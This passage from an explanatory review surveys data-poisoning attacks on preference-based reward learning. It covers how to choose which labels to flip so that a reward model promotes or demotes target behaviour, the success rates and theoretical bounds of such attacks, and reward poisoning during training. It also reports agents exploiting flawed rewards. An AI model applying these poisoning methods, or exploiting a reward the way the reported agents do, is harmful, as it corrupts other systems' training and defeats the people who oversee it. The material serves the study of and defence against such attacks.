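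The attack is hard to plan because the attacker controls the labels, but success depends on θ, the weights that the system's owner will later find by training on those labels. To evaluate one set of flips exactly, the attacker would have to train a reward model on it. With 1,250 comparisons and a budget of 12 flips, there are about 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets, far too many to try. Researchers call this a bi-level problem because one optimisation (the owner's training) sits inside another (the attacker's choice).

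Standard optimisation methods don't apply directly either, because they follow a slope in small steps and a label can't change by a small amount. The success rate also moves in jumps, as the target overtakes one clip after another, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

The attacker also doesn't know the full range of clips that the reward model will have to score, and has to estimate success on a sample, such as the dataset itself. Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough sample clips, the best success rate on the sample is at most slightly below the best on the full range. The guarantee is weak in practice. For a reward model with ten adjustable weights, an error of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires about 700,000 sample clips, but their MuJoCo training sets hold 2,500. The proof also assumes that the sum of two possible reward functions is itself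 possible, which is true of linear models but not, in general, of neural networks. Whether the attacks work therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Searching with gradients

The first family of attacks makes the problem smooth, solves the smooth version, and rounds the answer back to whole flips:

1. Let each label take any value between 0 and 1, so that 0.3 would mean a 30% vote for the second clip.
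2. Replace the success rate with a smooth stand-in, the target's score minus the average score of the sample clips.
3. Calculate how much this margin would change if each label moved slightly, and move the labels in the direction that raises it.
4. Flip the B labels for which the calculation suggests the largest change, and leave the others alone.

Step 3 has to predict the result of retraining without doing it. When training has finished, the loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction. Changing a label slightly tilts the loss, and the minimum moves to a nearby point. If L is the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply it curves, the weights move by

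dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ (d∇L/dδ)

Flipping a label moves the minimum of the loss further where the loss is less sharply curved. In the worked example, the model in effect has one weight, the score gap. If the target wins a share p of n comparisons, the gap moves by 1/(n p (1 − p)) per unit change in a label. That is 1.1 for the target's 10 comparisons, with p at 0.1, and 0.008 for two clips that annotators compared 500 times and found equally good. A flip on the target's comparisons therefore has about 140 times as much effect, so an attacker who follows the formula will focus on sparse parts of the data.

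The prediction is approximate because a flip is the largest possible change to a label. In the example, the formula gives a movement of 1.1 for the first flip, but the true movement is 0.8.

Different random starting weights lead to different trained models, so Wu and colleagues run the calculation on several randomly initialised networks and average the suggested changes before choosing the flips. A variant that first trained the attacker's network, as in earlier work on data poisoning, had a success rate of nearly zero in MuJoCo. They think the variant is fragile when the attacker doesn't know the starting weights.

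That result is odd, because the formula for the moving minimum strictly holds only for a trained network. It suggests that the gradient attack's success in MuJoCo depends little on accurately predicting the retrained model. On a linear reward model, where training reaches the same minimum from any starting point, the variant did better than the averaging method, as the theory predicts.

The method also becomes computationally demanding with large inputs. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights needs a matrix with 100 million entries. A standard way of avoiding the full matrix took about 12 hours per attack on Atari. A cruder approach worked best there. It compressed each image to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then attacked a small network trained on those numbers.

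### Flipping the nearest comparisons

The second family skips the prediction altogether. To promote a target, the attacker looks at the losing clip in every comparison, ranks the comparisons by how close that clip is to the target, and flips the nearest B. To demote a target, the attacker does the same with the winning clips. Wu and colleagues call this rank-by-distance and try three measures of distance:

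- the ordinary straight-line distance between the two clips' raw data;
- the difference between the scores that a clean reward model gives them;
- the distance between the clips' internal representations in a clean reward model.

The first measure needs no model. An attacker can sort the 1,250 distances almost instantly, and a malicious annotator could apply the measure by eye, voting for any clip that looks like the target. The target in these experiments is a clip from the dataset, so the comparison it lost will normally rank first.

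A linear reward model, which scores a clip by a weighted sum of its features, shows why such a simple rule can do well. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that in such a model a flipped label shifts the slope of the loss by a fixed amount, the difference between the features of the two clips. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based training of language models, and "offline" means that the preference data are fixed in advance. Combining their result with the formula above, the change in the target's score from one flip is roughly

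φ(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ [ φ(loser) − φ(winner) ]

where φ is the list of a clip's features. If the loser is the target itself, the loser's part of this expression is always positive, and if the loser closely resembles the target, it is usually large. Rank-by-distance in effect looks for a large loser term, and ignores both the curvature H and the winner. It therefore wastes flips on comparisons in which both clips resemble the target, because the two terms nearly cancel.

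The gradient method accounts for all of this, but through a chain of approximations: fractional labels, a stand-in for the success rate, unknown starting weights and, for images, heavy compression. Wu and colleagues note that it is a heuristic too. At small budgets, both methods probably choose many of the same comparisons, because only a few strongly affect the target. The gradient method is more useful when the attacker has used up the obvious flips and must choose among comparisons whose connection with the target is less clear. The MuJoCo results fit this account, since the two families of methods performed similarly when the attacker flipped 1 to 5% of labels, and the gradient method did better at larger budgets.

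### What the attacks achieved

The MuJoCo experiments used Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d. Each task had 1,250 training pairs of 30-step clips from a random policy, labelled using the simulator's reward. A budget of 1% therefore allowed about 12 flips, 5% about 62, and 10% 125. The reward model was a small neural network with a middle layer of 32 units. Wu and colleagues repeated each control experiment five times with freshly collected data and reported the averages. They promoted the clip that the clean model ranked lowest, so its success rate started near zero.

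The figures for the best attack in each case were:

| Data | Attack | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Promotion | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper | Promotion | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2d | Promotion | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari (Pong, Breakout, Qbert) | Promotion | 5% | Nearly 50% |
| Hopper | Demotion | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Product reviews, neural reward model | Both | 1% | 60–70% |
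| Product reviews, neural reward model | Both | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear reward model | Both | 10% | 100% |

In Reacher and Walker2d, flipping 125 comparisons raised the worst clip in the dataset only to about the middle of the ranking, far lower than in Hopper, and the study doesn't establish why. An operator can't assume that one robot task is as vulnerable as another.

Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in MuJoCo. In Hopper, rank-by-distance needed only about a dozen flips to move the best clip nearly to the bottom of the ranking, and it beat the gradient method with that many flips. Demotion may also be more useful to someone who wants to damage a robot's training, since it makes the reward model undervalue the best behaviour it has seen. But even the best of these short clips shows only a robot that happened to do well for a moment.

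On Atari, where the reward model takes images as input, promotion was less successful than in MuJoCo, and the best gradient attack and the best distance rule did about equally well. In demotion, the distance rules did better in nearly every case. No single measure of distance was best across the games. Comparing raw pixels worked best of the three in Qbert and worst in Breakout, while using the clean model's scores worked slightly better in Pong. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which attack to use, so results for the best attack on each task somewhat overstate what one attempt would achieve. In both MuJoCo and Atari, attacks on five targets at once did about as well as attacks on one.

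The product review data consisted of 4,500 training comparisons derived from Amazon ratings. A linear model and a neural network predicted new comparisons about equally well, with 91.5% and 92.3% accuracy, but the attacker needed twice as many flips to reach 100% success on the linear model. An operator who chose on accuracy alone would therefore pick the more vulnerable neural network. The neural network had fitted all its training labels, and a model that does this also fits the false ones.

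A language-model dataset was even more vulnerable, and flipping 0.3% of its labels gave the attacker almost complete success. Many of its answers were identical, so the attacker could find many comparisons directly relevant to the target.

These experiments don't establish how the effect grows with the number of flips. For language models, *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the size of the effect. It is unclear whether reward models for control follow the same pattern, and the large differences between Hopper and the other two MuJoCo tasks suggest that a single curve won't fit all three.

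### An attacker who knows less

Knowing the design of the reward network made little difference in MuJoCo. The black-box attacker used a substitute network with a middle layer of 16 units instead of 32, and did essentially as well as an attacker that knew the true design. This was a mild test, because the substitute was a smaller version of the same kind of network. Atari provides stronger evidence, because the best gradient attack there used a substitute that took only 20 numbers per image as input and had a different structure from the real model. The simplest distance rule doesn't depend on the network.

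Wu and colleagues found that the success rate fell relatively slowly, both in MuJoCo and on Atari, when the attacker could see and flip only a subset of the comparisons. In the worked example, an attacker with access to a random half of the 1,000 labels would on average reach four or five of the target's nine losses. Flipping those would bring the target about level with its opponents rather than far ahead.

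In these tests, the attacker always has a finished set of comparisons to study before choosing which to flip. In the usual training loop, comparisons keep arriving as the agent learns, so an attacker has to decide on each label when it comes up. The distance rule would adapt easily, because an annotator could flip every comparison in which a clip close enough to the target loses, but the gradient method would have to predict clips that don't exist yet.

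The poisoned models' overall accuracy did not reveal the attacks either. In MuJoCo, the attacks had a limited effect on accuracy on held-out comparisons, especially when the attacker flipped 1 to 5% of labels, although neither method was designed to avoid detection. Accuracy also fell only slightly on Atari clips and product reviews. An operator who suspects a particular kind of behaviour could detect the poisoning better by testing the model on fresh comparisons of that behaviour alone. In the worked example, that test would show accuracy falling from 90% to 10%. Wu and colleagues also tried several existing defences against poisoned data, but none consistently stopped the attacks.

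### What success means in these experiments

The study measures success only by how the reward model ranks a clip, and uses the lowest reward as a stand-in for "unsafe". The team does not report training a MuJoCo or Atari agent on a poisoned reward model in either the main text or the appendix. The only model they trained on poisoned rewards was a language model. The experiments are good evidence that flipped labels can corrupt a reward model for control, but they don't show how a robot trained with that reward model would behave.

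A promoted clip might have little influence on an agent even if the reward model ranks it first. Suppose the attack promoted a fall in Hopper, raising its score to 3 per step, while ordinary hopping scored 1 per step. Falling ends the episode, so a robot that fell after 30 steps would collect 90, while one that hopped for the full 1,000 steps would collect 1,000. The agent would still learn to hop. To make it fall, an attacker would have to make the reward model penalise staying upright, which requires changing the scores of much more behaviour than one clip shows.

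### How many comparisons would it take to enforce a whole policy?

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied this harder goal mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker tries to make the learner adopt a chosen target policy by adding new comparisons to the dataset instead of flipping existing ones. The learner fits a linear reward model to the preference labels and then finds the best policy for that reward.

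The proof works backwards from the target policy. If the learner only maximises reward, the target must always take the same action in a given state. It must also earn more reward, by some safety margin, than every policy that differs from it in one state. Each of these conditions rules out some reward weights, and the attack succeeds if the fitted weights fall in the region that remains. Each comparison the attacker adds pulls the weights towards that region, though uncorrupted comparisons may pull them back.

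In the other version, the learner has to stay close to a reference policy, such as a previously trained model. For this case, Nika and colleagues show that the attacker needs at most about

(1/ξ) × [ λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖ / (1 − γ)² ]

added comparisons. Here n is the number of honest comparisons, ω is a set of reward weights that produces the target policy and ‖ω‖ is its length, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, γ is the discount factor, and ξ is a constant of about 0.28.

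With λ and ‖ω‖ both equal to 1 and no honest data, the bound is 4 comparisons. With 1,000 honest comparisons and γ at 0, it is about 7,200, or about seven false comparisons for each honest one. With γ at 0.99, a common setting for robot control, it exceeds 70 million. This last figure is an artefact of the proof, which allows for the worst case at every step, so it is not an estimate of how many comparisons a good attack would need.

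All of the bounds for learners with a reward model are upper bounds. They guarantee that a successful attack of a certain size exists, but a much smaller one might work, and the attacker needs no false comparisons if the honest data already favour the target policy. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the number of false comparisons the attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, which is a stronger claim than the proofs establish for these learners.

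Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training language models on preference labels without a separate reward model. But the bound shrinks as the honest dataset grows, and eventually rules out nothing. They also find that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to a learner with a reward model, as the target policy gets further from the reference policy.

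The assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the environment completely and can produce a pair of trajectories with any exact difference in features. In Hopper, the physics would limit which pairs exist. The attack constructed in the proof also repeats the same comparison many times, which a simple check for duplicates would catch. The result still makes a useful contrast with the experiments of Wu and colleagues. A large honest dataset does little to protect one clip if few of the comparisons involve it, but enforcing a whole policy requires shifting all the reward weights against what the honest data support.

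### When too few flips are available

Nika and colleagues left label flipping to future work. Yang and colleagues took it up for DPO, in the case where the policy's preference for each answer depends on a weighted sum of the answer's features. As in a linear reward model, each flip shifts the slope of the loss by a fixed vector v, which depends on the two answers and not on the current weights. Training stops where the slope is zero. If g is the slope that the clean data produce at the attacker's target policy, the attacker has to find a set of flips whose vectors cancel it:

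sum of v over the flipped labels = −g

With this equation, choosing which labels to flip becomes a kind of packing problem. Each flip can add to the sum only once, and the attacker wants to use as few flips as possible.

Different sets of flips can have nearly the same sum, so an attacker may be able to get nearly the same effect with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that reduces the number of flips in any existing label-flipping attack on language-model training while preserving its effect. The reduction was largest when the reward model had few features relative to the size of the dataset. The equation suggests that this is because, with 10 features, a smaller set of flips has to match only 10 numbers, and 1,000 comparisons offer many ways to match them approximately. The success rates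 in MuJoCo and on Atari may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same number of flips.

The same equation also shows when a budget is too small. If no vector is longer than B, then K flips can't cancel a slope longer than K × B. Yang and colleagues sharpen this by considering the directions of the vectors. They prove that no attack with K or fewer flips can succeed if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² [ K + μK(K − 1) ]

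where ε is the leftover slope that the attacker will tolerate, and μ, the coherence, measures how closely the two most similar vectors line up. It is 0 if all the vectors are at right angles and 1 if any two lie along the same line. Vectors that point the same way add up efficiently, and vectors at right angles don't.

Suppose g has length 5, B is 1 and the attacker tolerates no leftover. The condition then rules out every attack with up to 24 flips if μ is 0, up to 9 if μ is 0.2, and up to 4 if μ is 1. Repetitive datasets take fewer flips to attack, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the language-model dataset with many identical answers was vulnerable.

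Because μ depends only on the two most similar vectors, one pair of duplicate comparisons sets it to 1, even if the other 998 are quite different. The condition then gives no more protection than the simple limit of K × B. A second condition in the paper avoids this weakness by measuring how strongly all the vectors together can push in any one direction. If a dataset meets either condition, attacks of that size are impossible, but if it meets neither, an attack may still exist, and determining whether one does is computationally intractable in general.

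An attack can be easy to find when one exists. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences between written answers. One was an elaborate method from the mathematics of lattices, and the other repeatedly flipped the label whose vector lined up best with what remained to be cancelled. Both found the same seven flips, but the second was about 5,000 times faster. The researchers had built the target from a known set of seven flips, so a solution was certain to exist. The test therefore doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target it chose itself.

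These conditions don't yet cover preference-trained robots or game-playing agents. In a neural reward model, the effect of a flip changes as the weights change, so the effects can't be added up as fixed vectors. The vectors are fixed in a linear reward model, so the same reasoning would limit how far flips can move its weights. But a separate stage of reinforcement learning then turns those weights into behaviour, and Yang and colleagues point out that their guarantees don't extend to the final policy, because it also depends on the training algorithm and the type of policy.

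## Does an agent trained on a corrupted reward model behave badly?

It can, and in simulation, agents trained on heavily corrupted labels often lose most of their return. But a corrupted reward model doesn't always produce bad behaviour, because a false score affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can reach the overrated behaviour and gain by repeating it. The recent experiments that train robots on wrong labels measure return rather than safety violations, so they are better evidence of poor performance than of danger.

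### How training magnifies a small error

A test of a reward model averages its errors over a set of clips, but a trained agent doesn't behave like the average clip. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highest, including behaviour that the model overrates.

Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for each step it walks and 0 for each step it kneels. The reward model's only mistake is to give kneeling 5 per step. If kneeling makes up 1 in 10,000 steps of the training data, the model's average error is 0.0005 per step, and few tests would reveal it. But a robot that kneels for an episode of 1,000 steps collects 5,000 in predicted reward, against 1,000 for walking. Training therefore favours kneeling, and the true return falls from 1,000 to zero.

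In the usual training loop, annotators would soon see clips of the kneeling robot and mark them down, which would lower the false score. The error persists if labelling has already ended or the attacker also controls the labels on the new clips.

A successful promotion attack can also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the attack raises a clip's score to 2 per step, higher than 90% of the clips in the dataset. If steady hopping scores 2.5, the agent learns to hop instead of performing the target behaviour.

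Distance can protect the agent too. Suppose the model gives a reward of 10 per step in a state that takes 500 steps to reach, with no reward on the way, while hopping earns 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, staying in that state is worth 1,000 to an agent already there, but only about 6.6 from the start of the episode, because every step of delay shrinks the value by 1%. Hopping is worth 100 from the start, so the agent hops.

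Some high-reward movements also can't be repeated often enough to earn the most reward overall. If a leap earns 10 per step for 30 steps, but the robot then needs 200 steps without reward to recover, the leap averages about 1.3 per step. An agent that can earn 1.5 per step by hopping does better to hop.

The effect also depends on when the task ends an episode. Falling earns Hopper little, even if the corrupted model rewards it highly, because a fall ends the episode, but nothing ends a HalfCheetah episode early. If a corrupted model gave 3 per step to a cheetah lying on its back and 1 per step to a running one, the agent would learn to lie down, because over 1,000 steps that would earn 3,000 and running would earn 1,000.

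### When a low average error is enough

The kneeling robot illustrates a general relationship between a model's error and the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward the agent earns than the best possible policy. Let ε be the model's average absolute error per step on the training data. Suppose neither the trained policy nor the best policy visits any situation more than C times as often as it appears in the training data. The model's prediction of either policy's average reward is then off by at most Cε per step.

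If the training algorithm finds the policy with the highest predicted reward, that policy can fall short of the best one in only two ways. The model may have undervalued the best policy by up to Cε, and it may have overvalued the trained one by up to Cε. So

regret per step ≤ 2Cε

With ε at 0.01 and C at 5, the agent loses at most 0.1 per step. In the kneeling example, C is 10,000, because a robot that always kneels does so 10,000 times as often as kneeling occurs in the data. The bound on the loss is then 10 per step, which is uninformative because the robot can never lose more than 1 per step.

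Low error on the training data therefore guarantees low regret only if the data cover what the agent does after training. The clips of random behaviour that Wu and colleagues used in MuJoCo don't meet this condition. High accuracy on held-out comparisons guarantees even less than a low ε, because accuracy depends on which clip scores higher but not on the size of the gap. An attacker who concentrates false labels on rare behaviour can greatly increase regret while barely raising ε.

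The system's owner can keep C small either by collecting new labels as the agent's behaviour changes or by forcing the policy to stay close to the behaviour in the data. Staying close also limits how much the agent can improve.

### What theory says about false rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well an agent can do when it knows that some of its rewards may be false. In their model, every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into an observed reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, but the researchers judge it by R. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A software bug or a hijacked signal could also corrupt the reward. The theory doesn't involve preference labels, but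 an agent trained on a reward model with false scores is in much the same position.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 when the robot bakes cakes, and the readings are either both true or both reversed. The robot sees the same numbers in either case, so it divides its time the same way. If it showers all day, it earns the full true reward in one case and none in the other. If it splits its time equally, it earns half in both, and no strategy guarantees more. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

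This result is unsurprising, since unlimited corruption destroys any connection between the observed reward and the true one. A more useful result assumes a much easier problem, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, many states have high true rewards, and at most two states are corrupt. Even then, the agent's average regret can approach the worst possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step.

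The proof swaps two states. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best. But there is another possible world, with the same readings, in which that state has the lowest true reward and the worst-looking state has the highest. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, because it can read a state's reward only while it is in that state. An agent that reasons carefully about which readings may be false fails in the same way as one that trusts them all.

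Two random errors among 100 states would rarely do this, because the chance that they include the best-looking state is only 2%. But an attacker can choose the state, and even without an attacker, the agent's search for high readings leads it to states where the reading is too high. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

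The proof holds only if the agent cannot check a state's reward from any other state. Suppose at most q states give false reports, and the agent can learn about each state from more than 2q others. Most of the reports about each state must then be true, and the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. Reports from a single state that the designers know to be safe, such as the robot's home laboratory, would also be enough.

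Preference labels partly meet this condition, because annotators can judge a clip of kneeling while the agent is doing something else. But the theorem assumes that false reports depend on where the agent is when it receives them, as with a faulty sensor, whereas a bribed annotator lies about the same behaviour wherever the agent is. A majority vote would still work if more than 2q annotators judged every behaviour and at most q of them were dishonest, but the standard loop usually collects only one label for each pair of clips.

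Another way to limit the damage is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states that score above a threshold, instead of choosing the top one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step under the same easy conditions, compared with nearly 1 for the other agents. The guarantee requires good states to be plentiful and corrupt ones rare. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for tasks in which the agent can't stay in one state, but it has to estimate the value of every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. Ordinary random exploration doesn't give the same protection, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that acts at random will usually end up there.

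The theory describes worst cases in environments with a finite number of states. A neural reward model spreads each error to similar behaviour, and the agent never visits most possible states. Experiments are needed to show how often training produces such failures.

### Failures without an attacker

Some of the earliest failures happened with accurate labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute the endless Pong rallies to changes in the agent's behaviour as it learns. If all the labels come from the start of training, they cover only the mistakes the agent makes early on.

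This failure would look mild from the score alone, because an endless rally earns zero, which is better than losing by 21 points. But the agent no longer plays to win. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up, also described agents that exploited errors in their learned rewards.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap on two tasks for a simulated walking robot. A script labelled pairs of clips according to their true returns, and a reward model learned from those labels. Agents guided by the model earned substantially less than agents guided by the true reward, even though no one had tampered with the labels. The model's scores bunched in the middle of the range, so it didn't distinguish well between good and bad behaviour. Comparing a poisoned agent with one trained on the true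 reward would therefore overstate the attack's effect, because some of the loss happens without it.

### Robots trained on wrong labels

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) goes further than the label-flipping studies by training control policies on the corrupted reward models and measuring the policies' returns. The researchers used three walking or running robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo tasks in which a perfect return is 1,000, and three robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. A script labelled each pair of clips by their true returns, and the researchers then made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong. The number of labels ranged from 1,000 for Walker and HalfCheetah to 80,000 for the arm's hammering task.

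The experiments used two main ways of choosing which labels to make wrong. Uniform noise flips labels at random. Adversarial noise targets RIME, the agents' training method, which keeps labels that agree with its reward model's current predictions and corrects those that disagree strongly. The adversary flips the labels for which the false answer is closest to the model's predictions, so that RIME is unlikely to correct them. This requires knowing the true answers and the current state of the model.

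Each cell gives the average final return over five runs, first with uniform noise and then with adversarial noise:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 898 | 633 / 822 | 363 / 550 | 120 / 217 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 565 | 555 / 531 | 473 / 408 | 309 / 26 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | 575 / 508 | 328 / 432 | 313 / 85 | 102 / 79 |
| Sweep Into (arm) | 3,467 / 1,416 | 1,331 / 346 | 1,718 / 87 | 220 / 40 |
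| Hammer (arm) | 4,058 / 2,231 | 2,616 / 869 | 2,391 / 814 | 972 / 444 |
| Button Press (arm) | 3,806 / 3,069 | 3,395 / 2,196 | 2,782 / 714 | 1,238 / 398 |

Wrong labels clearly damage these agents. Raising the rate of random label errors from 10% to 40% cut the return by more than half on every task, and by 86% on Walker. The final returns don't include agents trained on clean labels, so they don't show how much the first 10% of errors reduced the return.

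Adversarial noise did more harm than uniform noise in all 12 arm comparisons. On Button Press with 30% of labels wrong, it cut the return from 2,782 to 714, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. It produced the lowest returns in nine of the 12 comparisons, although Li and colleagues write that it did so in every arm task. In the other three, another kind of noise did slightly or substantially more damage.

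The results for the walking robots are less consistent. Adversarial noise was worse than uniform noise at every level in HalfCheetah and at three of four levels in Quadruped, but in Walker it did less harm at every level. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME's ability to filter out errors depends on the task. The adversary's strategy may also contribute, because a false label that agrees with the model's prediction is hard to detect but changes the model very little.

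Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On Sweep Into, the average return under uniform noise was higher with 30% of labels wrong than with 20%. At 30%, the standard deviation (2,078) was larger than the average (1,718). Five runs of an experiment like this are enough to detect a collapse but not a modest effect.

The study also flipped labels that a tired or careless person might get wrong. In one version, it flipped labels for pairs of clips that looked alike and that the reward model scored almost equally. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, HalfCheetah's average return was 0.04, compared with 309 under uniform noise. Several such combinations did more harm than either criterion alone. For one combination, the researchers tried several weightings of the two criteria and reported the most damaging one for each condition, which makes the damage look larger than an attacker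 would achieve with one guess.

A HalfCheetah with a return of 0.04 has hardly moved forward, but it may be lying still or thrashing about. None of these experiments counted safety violations or used false labels to teach a particular behaviour. They tested how much wrong labels degrade an agent, which is closer to sabotage than to teaching a robot something dangerous. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on noisy labels in four MuJoCo running tasks, but they were studying how to serve users with different tastes.

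The results also depend on RIME, because the adversarial labels were designed to get past its filter. They therefore provide little evidence of how an agent without a filter would respond. In most comparisons, at least one method without a filter did better than RIME, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the filter's errors in identifying reliable labels.

### Why the position of the errors matters more than their number

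Random errors weaken a reward model's rankings long before they reverse them. Even with 40% of labels flipped at random, a clip that honest annotators prefer 90% of the time still wins 58% of its comparisons. With only 1,000 labels, though, random variation can obscure that small advantage, and the agent's return falls.

Labeling errors can be less harmful than random ones when they fall on pairs that are nearly equal. Li and colleagues had vision-language models label clips in place of people. In CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the smallest model got 46% of the labels wrong, which is almost as bad as guessing. An agent trained on its labels still had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with the same share of random errors (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at almost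 the same angle, so they taught the agent little that was false.

The pattern did not hold for the larger models. One of them got 7% of the labels wrong, and its agent did worse than an agent trained with random errors at the same rate, scoring −158 against −22. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so the comparison is weak. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, none of the three models produced a successful agent.

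Human labels can contradict the simulator's reward more often than random labels would. Yang, Hsu and colleagues examined two public sets of human preferences for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, a task from the Adroit collection. The labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The researchers treat all this disagreement as noise, but some of it may reflect something the annotators valued that the simulator's reward left out, such as smooth movement.

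Some agents trained on these labels still did well. The researchers' own method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two sets, and an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1. A third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. The first two methods learn a policy from preferences without first fitting an explicit reward model, so their scores aren't evidence that a corrupted reward model is harmless. LiRE uses a reward model, but the researchers attribute its low scores to its need for clips that appear in many comparisons, not to the wrong labels.

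The recorded data probably also help. All three methods learn offline, and offline algorithms usually discourage the agent from straying far from the recorded behaviour. If the recordings contain competent movements, an agent can do fairly well even when its feedback is poor. An agent that explores freely lacks this protection. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, Yang, Hsu and colleagues flipped labels at random, and every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the share of wrong labels approached 50%.

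These human labels also make attacks harder to spot. If honest annotators can contradict the simulator's reward more than half the time, a few dozen labels from an attacker won't stand out for contradicting it.

### Can false labels teach a chosen behaviour?

Someone who controls all the labels can teach an agent a new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons that they labelled themselves in under an hour. They also taught HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. In the Atari driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background sometimes confused it.

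None of these was an attack, but they show how far labels can push an agent from a task's usual goal. The standard version of Hopper ends the episode when the robot leans too far, which would prevent a backflip. Christiano and colleagues removed that rule from their robot tasks, so the robot could tip over and keep collecting reward. They also labelled clips throughout training, which let them reward each small improvement. An attacker who flips 1% of someone else's labels has much less influence and has to overcome the honest ones.

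Wu and colleagues flipped 1%, 3% and 5% of the labels in a safety dataset and trained a language model on the resulting reward model. The language model gave the attacker's chosen response 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time, respectively, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

This may not carry over to robots. The dataset is unusually easy to poison because many of its answers are identical, and clips of a moving robot rarely are. The reward model also scores a complete response, which the language model can produce whenever it sees the prompt. A robot has to reach the target movement through a long series of motor commands, and may find something that scores higher along the way. Wu and colleagues also ran the language-model experiment only once, because of its cost.

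For control tasks, two studies each carried out half of a direct test. Wu and colleagues chose specific targets in MuJoCo and Atari but measured only how the reward model ranked them. Li and colleagues trained agents but did not choose a target.

In the MuJoCo tasks with a speed limit, speeding would probably be the easiest dangerous behaviour to teach. An attacker would only have to flip the comparisons in which annotators preferred a slower run within the limit to a faster run over it.

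## What happens when the reward is altered while the agent trains?

An attacker who can write to the reward signal doesn't have to work through annotators and a neural network, and a false reward can redirect an agent very effectively. Researchers have tested this kind of attack on many deep-learning agents, training them to the end and measuring their performance.

### A fixed rule gives the agent a different task

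An adversarial MDP changes only the reward rule. At each step, the attacker replaces the true reward with the one the false rule assigns to the agent's state and action. These rewards are consistent with each other, so the agent's critic converges on sensible values for the wrong task.

Xu and colleagues (2022) assume that a capable learner solves this altered task and takes actions close to the optimal ones for most of its training.

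Consider a task with one state and two actions. The best action gives a reward of 1.0, and the attacker's target action gives 0.4. The attacker subtracts a penalty only when the agent takes the best action. Any penalty above 0.6 makes the target action appear better. With a penalty of 0.7, the best action appears to give 0.3, so the agent settles on the target.

Penalising the best action requires changing few rewards, because a learning agent soon stops taking an action that seems to earn little. If the agent still explores the best action on 5% of 100,000 training steps, the attacker changes 5,000 rewards. The attacker could instead add a bonus of 0.7 to the target action, but the agent takes that action on the other 95,000 steps, so this would mean changing 19 times as many rewards.

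Xu and colleagues checked this in MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. After the first few rounds of training, the agents rarely took the penalised actions.

### Long-run value sets the size of the penalty

In the one-state task, the agent's choice doesn't affect what happens next, so the attacker only has to overcome the difference in immediate reward. In most tasks, an action matters mainly because of the states it leads to.

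*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of five states, along which the agent moves left or right. The reward is −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

At that end, a penalty on moving right has to exceed about 1.39 to make the agent prefer walking into the wall. Moving right leads to the goal in four steps and is worth about 0.39 in total, while walking into the wall forever is worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. An attacker who looked only at immediate rewards would expect a tiny penalty to be enough, because both actions have the same immediate reward of −0.1.

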